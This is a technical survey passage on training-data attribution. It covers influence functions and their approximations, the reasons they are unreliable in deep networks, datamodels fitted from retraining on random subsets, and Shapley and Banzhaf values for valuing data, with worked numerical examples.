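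Scaling each vector to length 1 keeps passages with large overall gradients from ranking near the top for many unrelated queries. The resulting score is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which can rank passages but doesn't estimate how much the loss would change if one were removed. At two bytes per number, vectors for all 365 million passages would take about 48 terabytes.

Another approach, which has had narrower use, is to project gradients onto the Hessian's dominant eigenvectors. Schioppa and colleagues (2022), who set the earlier record of 300 million parameters, found these eigenvectors by Arnoldi iteration, which requires only repeated Hessian-vector products. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this approach on a language model with under 2 million analyzed parameters, where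 it gave poor estimates and used about 120 times as much compute per pair as EK-FAC.

DataInf (Kwon and colleagues, 2024) avoids inverting a large matrix that is the average of many simple ones. It inverts each simple matrix with an explicit formula and averages the results. As *LoRIF* (2026) notes, DataInf's experiments focused on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This keeps the gradients small, but in this setting the method doesn't measure the influence of pretraining data.

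### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do without the inverse Hessian altogether. Their program wanders around the trained parameters. At each step it moves slightly downhill on the training loss, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back toward their trained values. Along the way it records the loss on every training example and every query. The influence score is the covariance of the two losses over the sampled parameters:

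$$\text{score}(z, q) = \text{Cov}\left(L(z,\theta),\, L(q,\theta)\right)$$

The score is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. (Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign, as Koh and Liang do.)

The covariance still depends implicitly on the inverse Hessian. Around the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the sampled parameters spread farther in flat directions than in steep ones, and the covariance matrix of their positions is the inverse Hessian of the summed training loss. For small movements, each loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement, so the covariance of the two losses is approximately $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, the influence estimate from before. The covariance also reflects the shape of the loss when it is not a simple bowl, and it exists even where the Hessian has no inverse.

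In retraining experiments, the method matched the best classical influence estimates. It works on any differentiable model, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. It needs no preparation, but each sample requires running the model on all the training examples and queries. Kreer and colleagues recommend it when there are few queries or the scores are for individual tokens, and EK-FAC when there are enough queries to justify its preparation.

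Accurate sampling is difficult in neural networks, and the usual guarantees may not hold. No established rule exists for choosing the strength of the pull or the amount of noise. These settings are part of the score's definition, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated. In a conference presentation, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list a scale of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens among the limitations.

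### Does better curvature give better attribution?

Influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, so a more accurate Hessian need not give more accurate scores. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and about 5,000 retraining runs per setting.

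Better curvature did help. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian had the highest linear datamodeling scores (LDS), followed by the Gauss-Newton version with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Hong and colleagues also divided the total loss of accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC among the successive approximations. For a network with eight layers, the shares were:

| Approximation | Curvature error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
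|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of exact Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The negative share means that the LDS rose slightly. The approximations that distort the matrix most don't always damage attribution most. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers caused 8% of the curvature error but nearly half the loss in LDS. The differences between methods narrowed as training went on.

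These networks were tiny and had no attention layers, so the ranking may not hold for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues applied EK-FAC's correction to compressed gradients on GPT-2-type models, found no clear benefit, and used plain K-FAC instead.

### What current software can handle

Two open-source libraries from 2026 have made these methods much easier to run. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory and arithmetic needed to handle gradients without approximating them further. A layer's gradient can be stored in full or as the inputs and output derivatives from which it is computed. For a passage of 512 tokens and a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, the inputs and output derivatives contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. For each layer and operation, the library uses the form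 it estimates will need less arithmetic.

The library processed data 3.2 times as fast, on average, as its fastest competitor. It ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 graphics processors, with each layer's inputs and output derivatives projected to 64 numbers. That run covered only 512 passages, or about 262,000 tokens, so it shows that the computation fits in memory but not that searching a pretraining collection this way is practical.

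Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, found that on one machine with eight A100 processors, their library could handle models of up to 72 billion parameters for plain inner products of gradients and up to 14 billion for EK-FAC. For very large training sets they recommend TrackStar, because it stores compressed gradients. Otherwise they recommend the method closest to full differentiation through the training run that the user's computing budget allows. Differentiating through the run requires copies of the model saved during training, which the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen do not provide for pretraining.

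Quirke and colleagues also compared the methods' accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times on subsets of the data. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, had an average LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates that calculation from a few saved copies of the model, scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The difficulty of scaling up cannot explain EK-FAC's low score, because the model had only 124 million parameters and EK-FAC used uncompressed gradients.

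## Why are influence estimates unreliable in deep networks?

Deep networks can break all three assumptions behind the influence formula: a true minimum, an invertible Hessian and a small change.

### The broken assumptions

Many parameter settings can fit the same training data equally well, and the starting point partly determines which one a training run reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples, with losses $\frac{1}{2}(a+b-2)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$. The only minimum is $a = b = 1$. Without the second example, every point where $a + b = 2$ is a minimum. Retraining without it from the trained parameters, called a warm start, changes nothing, because they already satisfy that condition. But if the original run started at $a = 1$, $b = 0$, retraining from there, called a cold start, ends at $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$. The influence formula gives an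 effect of zero, which matches the warm start but not the cold start.

Negative curvature is a problem because damping may be far too small to offset it. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined an image network whose steepest downward curvature was about −5, while typical damping was about 0.0001. Damping above 5 would make the curvature positive, but it would also shrink the estimated movement in a direction with a curvature of 1 to less than a sixth of its proper size. They also prove that the formula can make sense even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. If no direction is completely flat, a small change in an example's weight slightly moves the point where the gradient is zero, and the formula predicts its new position. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to end up there.

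When training stops early, continuing it without one example changes the model both because the example is gone and because training has gone further. Suppose training to estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stops at 3, short of the true mean of 4. Continuing without the 10 takes the estimate to 2.5, a change of −0.5. Finishing training on all five numbers would have raised the estimate by 1, so removing the 10 lowered it by 1.5.

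Finally, removing one example among millions rarely moves the parameters far enough to spoil a first-order estimate, but removing a large group can.

### The fragility experiments

Koh and Liang's estimates had matched the results of retraining on a network with 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether such estimates were also accurate for other networks. They began with the Iris dataset, four measurements for each of 150 flowers, because networks for it are small enough that the exact Hessian can be computed. They removed one flower at a time, continued training from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps, and compared the estimated and actual changes in loss on the test flower that the network predicted worst.

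The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the largest curvature of the loss rose.

The correlation also depended on the test point. On a small digit classifier like Koh and Liang's, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, even though Basu and colleagues checked only the 100 most influential training images for each. The estimates were much worse for training images at the 30th percentile of influence.

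They then tried larger image networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These are the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, using its 40 most influential training images:

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
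| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally worse for the larger networks, but weight decay did not always improve them. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals. With so few removals, two unrelated rankings would often correlate at 0.16 or more in either direction, so the smaller differences mean little.

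On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable here. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The largest curvature still rose with network size, so curvature probably doesn't explain the earlier decline. On larger datasets, however, accuracy fell sharply as networks grew.

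Epifano and colleagues argue that the tests of influence estimates may be at fault. In one comparison, two sets of estimates both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the retraining results, though only one followed the actual changes closely. On the digit data, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They could not say exactly where the tests fail, and they calculated influence from only the last layer's gradients. Their results weaken the claim that width and depth make influence estimates unreliable, but do not show that the estimates for large networks are accurate.

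### Five sources of error

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement comes from. They turned cold-start retraining into an influence estimate in five steps and recorded how much the network's outputs on the training data changed at each one. The table gives the average distances for ResNet-20, an image network trained on digits, and for a small language model. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

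| Source of error | What changes at this step | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from the trained parameters | 4.4 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | Damping adds a penalty for moving away from them | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | A new objective removes the effect of further training | 4.9 | 61.7 |
| Linearization | A linear approximation replaces the network | 0.001 | 5.0 |
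| Solver | An approximate solution replaces the exact one | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The first three sources accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network tested. For logistic regression, all five sources were close to zero. The size of the warm-start gap conflicts with a check by Basu and colleagues, who found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results.

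Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a digit classifier. More weight decay reduced every source of error. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so no amount of damping removes all the error.

### What influence functions estimate well

The third step in the table produces what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, the PBRF for removing example $z$ is the set of parameters that minimizes

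$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, which reverses $z$'s contribution to training. The third is the damping penalty. Together, they make the PBRF describe how the trained model would change if it unlearned one example while otherwise staying much the same.

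The penalty $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. If $y_i$ is the model's new output on example $i$, $y_i^s$ is its old output and $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of the output, then

$$D_i = \ell_i(y_i) - \ell_i(y_i^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y_i^s)^\top (y_i - y_i^s)$$

This is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the old output, so it is zero when the output stays the same. For half the squared error, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(y_i - y_i^s)^2$, which does not depend on the true label. Fitting the other examples better therefore does not reduce it, which removes the effect of further training.

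Suppose training on the five numbers stops at 3. Without damping, the PBRF for removing the 10 is 1.25, a change of −1.75. The influence estimate of the change is −1.4, whereas continuing training without the 10 produces a change of −0.5. The influence estimate is therefore much closer to the PBRF than to retraining.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. On digits, the correlation between the influence estimates for ResNet-20 and the actual changes in test loss was 0.09 for cold-start retraining, 0.02 for warm-start retraining and 0.81 for the PBRF. For a simpler network with two hidden layers, the correlations were −0.55, 0.22 and 0.98. They removed random examples, most of which probably had little effect, so the retraining results were harder to match than in tests that used only the most influential examples.

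Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples and for designing data-poisoning attacks. That is plausible for mislabeled examples, because a person can check the highest-ranked ones. But the PBRF doesn't show how a model trained from scratch without the data would have behaved, so it can't answer questions such as whether filtering a set of documents would have kept a model from learning a dangerous skill, or how much a publisher's pages improved a model's performance.

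### Correcting underestimates

Linearization caused little error in most of these networks, but it can matter a great deal in simpler models that have many parameters relative to their data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for the curvature that disappears with the removed example. For one example, the estimated change in the parameters becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(H - \frac{1}{n}H_z\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

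where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$ alone. For logistic regression, this equals the ordinary estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is a version of the example's leverage. It is the same correction that turned −1.2 into the exact −1.5 when we removed the 10 from the fully trained mean.

Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the rescaled individual effects. Removing both the 3 and the 10 changes the mean by −1.67. The ordinary estimates sum to −1.0 and the rescaled ones to −1.25. A Newton step, which recomputes the curvature with the whole group removed, gives the exact answer here. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) had already found Newton steps much more accurate than influence functions for groups, but they require a new matrix inversion for every group. Rescaling avoids these inversions, and its error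 is small when different examples affect the loss in nearly unrelated directions, as they often do in models with many parameters.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five image, text and audio datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The two methods agreed when there were far more examples than parameters or when the penalty on large parameters was strong. They also added a photograph of a car mislabeled as a truck to the training set. The ordinary estimates understated its effect, so a search for tampered data that used them could miss such an example.

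All of these models were logistic regressions, most of them trained on features from a fixed neural network. Rescaling does not address the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, so it is unlikely to make influence functions match retraining in deep networks.

### Predictions fade as training continues

Even a good estimate of an example's immediate effect may not hold later in training. If the loss is bowl-shaped, two training runs that differ slightly end at nearby minima, but where the loss curves downward, gradient descent pushes them apart. With a step size of 0.01, a difference along a direction with curvature −5 grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps.

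Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the parameters can diverge after a change of $\epsilon$ in an example's weight:

$$\|\theta_\epsilon - \theta_0\| \leq C\epsilon S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, $C$ limits how strongly the reweighting affects the gradients, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change between nearby parameters. This bound describes the worst case, but the actual divergence was also exponential in experiments that trained BERT to classify opinions and a ResNet to classify photographs.

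They then reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training from a saved copy of the model, and compared the influence scores with the changes in test loss at every step. They kept the order of the examples and all other random choices the same, so training randomness could not explain any disagreement. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and also declined.

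Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effects of a short period of further training. They used these short-term predictions to correct models' mistakes. For each wrong prediction, they relabeled the 50 training examples that most supported it and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabeling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

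### Do they work on large language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions usually performed poorly. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two models with about 7 billion parameters, then tested whether influence scores could find training examples of the same kind as a query. When half the training examples were harmful, DataInf, one method of estimating influence, ranked a harmful example first for 92.5% of harmful queries to Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, it did so for 7.3%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training example, scored 97.7%.

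One explanation Li and colleagues give is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, but the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the first and 91% after the second. This is a weak argument against influence functions, which also use the direction of the movement and its effect on the query. The main test is also flawed, because an example of the same kind as the query did not necessarily cause the output. They partly addressed this by fine-tuning on the examples each method selected. The representation-based selections gave better models on two tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the third.

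In a stricter test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the examples that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern, to check that the models had learned it from those examples. On average, the passages with high influence scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the negative results. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. One such example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But replacing their answers with refusals made the models decline more often, with a much larger effect than rewriting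 random examples. The scores therefore helped identify which examples to rewrite, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

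## What does retraining on many subsets of the data show?

Training models on random subsets of the data takes less compute than leave-one-out retraining. A model trained on a random half provides evidence about every example at once, because each example was either in that half or out of it. Averaging over many such models also reduces the noise from random differences between runs, which can hide the effect of a single example.

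### Models that saw an example and models that did not

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained image classifiers on random subsets of the data to study memorization. They defined an example's memorization score as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that a network classifies it correctly. If networks label a photograph correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.7. A training image's influence on a test image is the same difference, but in the probability of classifying the test image correctly. An image's memorization score is therefore its influence on itself, or self-influence.

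With 50,000 training images, leave-one-out retraining would take about 5 million runs to measure these differences with a typical error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang used a cheaper procedure:

1. Train a network on a random 70% of the training set.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets.
3. For each pair of a training image and a test image, find how often the networks that trained on the first classify the second correctly. Subtract the rate for the networks that did not train on it.

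"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" reports training 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, the typical error of a score is at most about 0.035, however many training images there are. But the score describes the effect of adding an image to a random 70% of the data, rather than to all the other images.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images, so memorizing the 32% was useful overall.

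Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on only one training image. When the increase was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same photo series.

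Retraining confirmed the links. Without the influential training images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the test images paired with them, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall decline. This supports Feldman's earlier theory that networks memorize because real data contains many rare kinds of example. The training data may include only one example of a rare kind, and training cannot distinguish a useful example from a mislabeled one.

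Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer on each subset, using fixed features from a network trained on the whole dataset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorized images, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features already reflected every training image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect. The same problem may affect influence estimates that use only the last layer's gradients, such as those of Epifano and colleagues.

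### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went further and fitted a function that predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its training set. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction of the training set, such as half.
2. Train a network from scratch on the subset.
3. Record the margin on the query, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
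4. After many repetitions, fit a linear function of which examples were present.

The prediction for a subset $S$ is

$$\hat f(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

where the weight $\theta_i$ is the predicted change in the margin from including example $i$. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a method called lasso regression. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training examples. It made a large difference: 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than 10,000 networks with it. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also shows that, if few examples matter, the number of models needed can be smaller than the number of training examples.

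Ilyas and colleagues trained nearly 4 million networks in total. For CIFAR-10, they used 300,000 networks, each trained on half the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train 40,000 a day. They used the same networks to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 60,000 images in the dataset.

On subsets not used for fitting, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. This correlation pools test images that differ greatly in difficulty, but the close relation also held for individual images. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs, although they had fitted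 the datamodels only to random subsets.

The weights also exposed duplicates between the training and test sets. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues showed human annotators the ten training images with the largest weights. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that one of the training images came from the same scene, so accuracy on those test images partly measures what the model memorized from training.

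Test images with similar weights depend on similar training data, so comparing weights can reveal groups that the labels do not distinguish. Ilyas and colleagues found clusters of images within a single class that shared a pose or color scheme. They also identified the main directions in which the weights varied. Retraining without the training images most important to one of these directions lowered accuracy on the test images at one end of that direction and raised it on those at the other end.

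Many predictions were brittle. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing at most 250 specific images from the 50,000 in the training set was enough to cause a misclassification. For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 were enough. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed over 90% of these estimates by retraining. The best alternative method they tried needed more than 600 removals to change the prediction for a fifth of the test images. Mislabeling training images had a larger effect than removing them. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels could change the prediction.

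### A photograph and its copy

Suppose a training set contains photograph A, an exact copy of A, and a different photograph, B. A model's performance rises by 10 if it trains on A, the copy or both, and by a further 6 if it also trains on B. The full set therefore raises performance by 16. The leave-one-out effects are 0 for A, 0 for the copy and 6 for B.

Now fit a datamodel to random samples in which each photograph has an independent 50% chance of appearing. Adding A raises performance by 10 if the copy is absent and by nothing if it is present. These cases are equally likely, so A's weight is 5. The copy's weight is also 5, B's is 6, and the constant $\theta_0$ is 2.5:

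| Training set | Actual performance | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.5 |
| A | 10 | 7.5 |
| A and the copy | 10 | 12.5 |
| A and B | 16 | 13.5 |
| All three | 16 | 18.5 |

Every prediction of performance is off by 2.5. The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both copies from the full set lowers performance by 10, but it also predicts that removing just one lowers performance by 5, when the true effect is zero.

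The weights depend on the sampling rate. If each photograph appears with probability $p$, A's weight is $10(1-p)$, the gain of 10 multiplied by the chance that the copy is absent. A's weight is therefore 9 at a rate of 10%, 3 at the 70% that Feldman and Zhang used, and 1 at 90%. B's weight is always 6. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data, where a datamodel fitted to 10% samples found a set of near-duplicates that one fitted to 50% samples missed. Small samples are better for finding effects shared by large groups, while large samples are better for predictions that depend on a few examples.

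### Why a linear function fits

It is surprising that a sum of separate effects can predict the result of a process as complicated as training a neural network. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They split the output into an average, a separate effect for each example, an extra effect for each pair, and so on for larger groups. The best linear fit captures the average and the separate effects, so its error comes entirely from the effects of pairs and larger groups. For A and its copy, the error of 2.5 is the pair effect.

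The explanation rests on noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are when two training sets partly overlap. To create the second set, keep each example's status (present or absent) with probability $\rho$ and draw it again otherwise. A separate effect carries over with strength $\rho$, a pair effect with strength $\rho^2$, and an effect that needs ten examples with strength $\rho^{10}$. If the outputs stay similar even when $\rho$ is small, the group effects must be small. Let $h(\rho)$ be the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output. Then

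$$\frac{\text{mean squared error of the best linear fit}}{\text{mean squared output}} \leq \frac{1-h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

For example, if $h(0.1)$ is 0.95, the error is at most about 5%. Saunshi and colleagues also developed a more precise way to estimate the error without fitting a datamodel. The number of models it needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set. When they applied it to 1,000 test images, the estimated error was below 10% for almost half of them.

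This measure can make the linear fit look better than it is, because the mean squared output includes the constant average. In the example with the copy, the error is about 5% of the mean squared output but 23% of the variance, the part that depends on the data. Saunshi and colleagues found the best fits for images that the networks classified confidently, correctly or not. A constant alone would fit such images well. The fit was worst for images near the boundary between classes, where a change in the data is most likely to change the prediction.

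The choice of measured output matters too. Suppose networks classify an image correctly whenever more than half of a group of similar images is in the training set. Removing one image from the group will rarely change the classification, but removing most of them will. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the effect of removing the group can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. The margin avoids some of this problem because it keeps rising after the probability of the correct class has leveled off near 1.

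### Shapley values for data

A datamodel predicts outputs, whereas a Shapley value divides up the credit for a model's performance. Ghorbani and Zou proposed this use in 2019, as did Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. A fourth condition beyond the three described earlier, called efficiency, requires the values to sum to the performance of the model trained on all the data, which fixes the formula's constant factor. The average over orders can also be written as an average over subsets:

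$$\text{value}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages an example's contribution within each size, then across sizes. Photograph A comes before its copy in half of all orders, so the values are 5, 5 and 6, which sum to 16.

These values match the datamodel's weights only because there are two copies. With three copies, each has a Shapley value of 3.33, and the values still sum to 10. In a datamodel fitted to 50% samples, each copy's weight is 2.5, because the other two are both absent from a quarter of the samples.

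Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling. They put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Each example's value is its average change over many orders. To save computation, they stop partway through an order once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, and count the contributions of the remaining examples in that order as zero.

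This still takes many training runs. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on how many orders are needed. For 1,000 examples whose contributions to accuracy lie between 0 and 1, about 53,000 orders are enough to estimate every value to within 0.01, with 95% probability. Without early stopping, that takes 53 million training runs. An error of 0.01 may still be too large, because the average value of 1,000 examples cannot exceed 0.001. Fewer orders are often enough in practice, since the bound allows for the worst case.

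Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation by using simple models or retraining only a network's top layer. In one experiment, they trained a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion on 1,155 pictures from a web image search and valued each picture by its effect on accuracy for expert-labeled images. Removing the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8% on a separate set of expert-labeled images.

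They also estimated the value of whole data sources, which requires far fewer estimates. Among 22 British health centers that contributed patient records, the one in Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the overall data, but healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham records did not differ significantly in age.

### Exact values for nearest neighbors

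Exact Shapley values require no retraining for a nearest-neighbor classifier, a simple model that gives a test example the most common label among the *k* training examples closest to it. Jia and colleagues found that they could sort the training examples by distance and then calculate every value in a single pass, from farthest to nearest.

With $k = 1$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the label of the *i*th closest example matches the test example's, and 0 otherwise. The farthest of $n$ examples has the value $c_n/n$, and the rest follow from

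$$\text{value}_i = \text{value}_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{i}$$

The formula is this simple because swapping one example for the next farther one can affect the prediction only if no closer example is present. Suppose there are three training examples, and the nearest and farthest have the right label but the second has a wrong one. The farthest has a value of $1/3$, the second $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and the nearest $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The values sum to 1, which is the accuracy with all three examples.

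Jia and colleagues applied their methods to datasets of up to 10 million examples, and the exact calculation was up to about 1,000 times as fast as sampling. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) introduced a version that was better at finding mislabeled examples on most datasets. But these values are exact only for a nearest-neighbor classifier, so using them for a neural network assumes that the same examples help both.

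### Training noise and the Banzhaf value

Shapley values can also be unstable. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, computed values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, so the ranking from one run barely predicted the ranking from another.

Part of the trouble is how the Shapley formula weights subsets. With 100 examples, each subset size gets 1% of the weight. There is only one empty subset, so an example's contribution when added to nothing counts for a full 1% of its value, and noise in that one comparison matters a great deal. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every subset the same weight:

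$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right]$$

Wang and Jia prove that, among all valuation rules that meet the Shapley conditions other than efficiency, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest disturbance to the performance scores before two clearly different examples can swap places in the ranking. In their experiments, it was also better than Shapley values at detecting bad data.

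The Banzhaf value is easy to estimate because every trained model can contribute to every example's score. To estimate it, take the average performance of models trained with the example and subtract the average for models trained without it. This is Feldman and Zhang's procedure with a 50% sampling rate. The Banzhaf value also equals the example's weight in a datamodel that predicts performance and is fitted without a penalty to independent 50% samples. The Banzhaf values for A, the copy and B are therefore 5, 5 and 6.

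Dropping efficiency makes the Banzhaf value a poor rule for dividing money. If there were ten copies of A, each would have a Shapley value of 1 but a Banzhaf value of about 0.02. Under the Banzhaf value, the ten copies would receive about 0.2 in total, although together they are worth 10.

### Can Shapley values select good data?

The examples with the highest Shapley values may not make the best training set. If B were worth 4 instead of 6, A and its copy would each have a value of 5, and B would have a value of 4. Someone choosing the two photographs with the highest values would pick A and its copy, which are worth 10 together, instead of A and B, which are worth 14.

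*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this objection. Without restrictions on how performance depends on the data, no method that uses only Shapley values can guarantee a better-than-chance comparison of two training sets, because very different situations can produce identical values. One of the paper's examples involves anonymous clients, but it can be described with three hospitals. In the first case, each hospital holds a different third of the useful data. In the second, the first two hospitals hold the same two thirds and the last holds the remaining third. Each hospital's Shapley value is one third in both cases, but combining the first and last hospitals' data gives two thirds of the full performance in the first case and all of it in the second.

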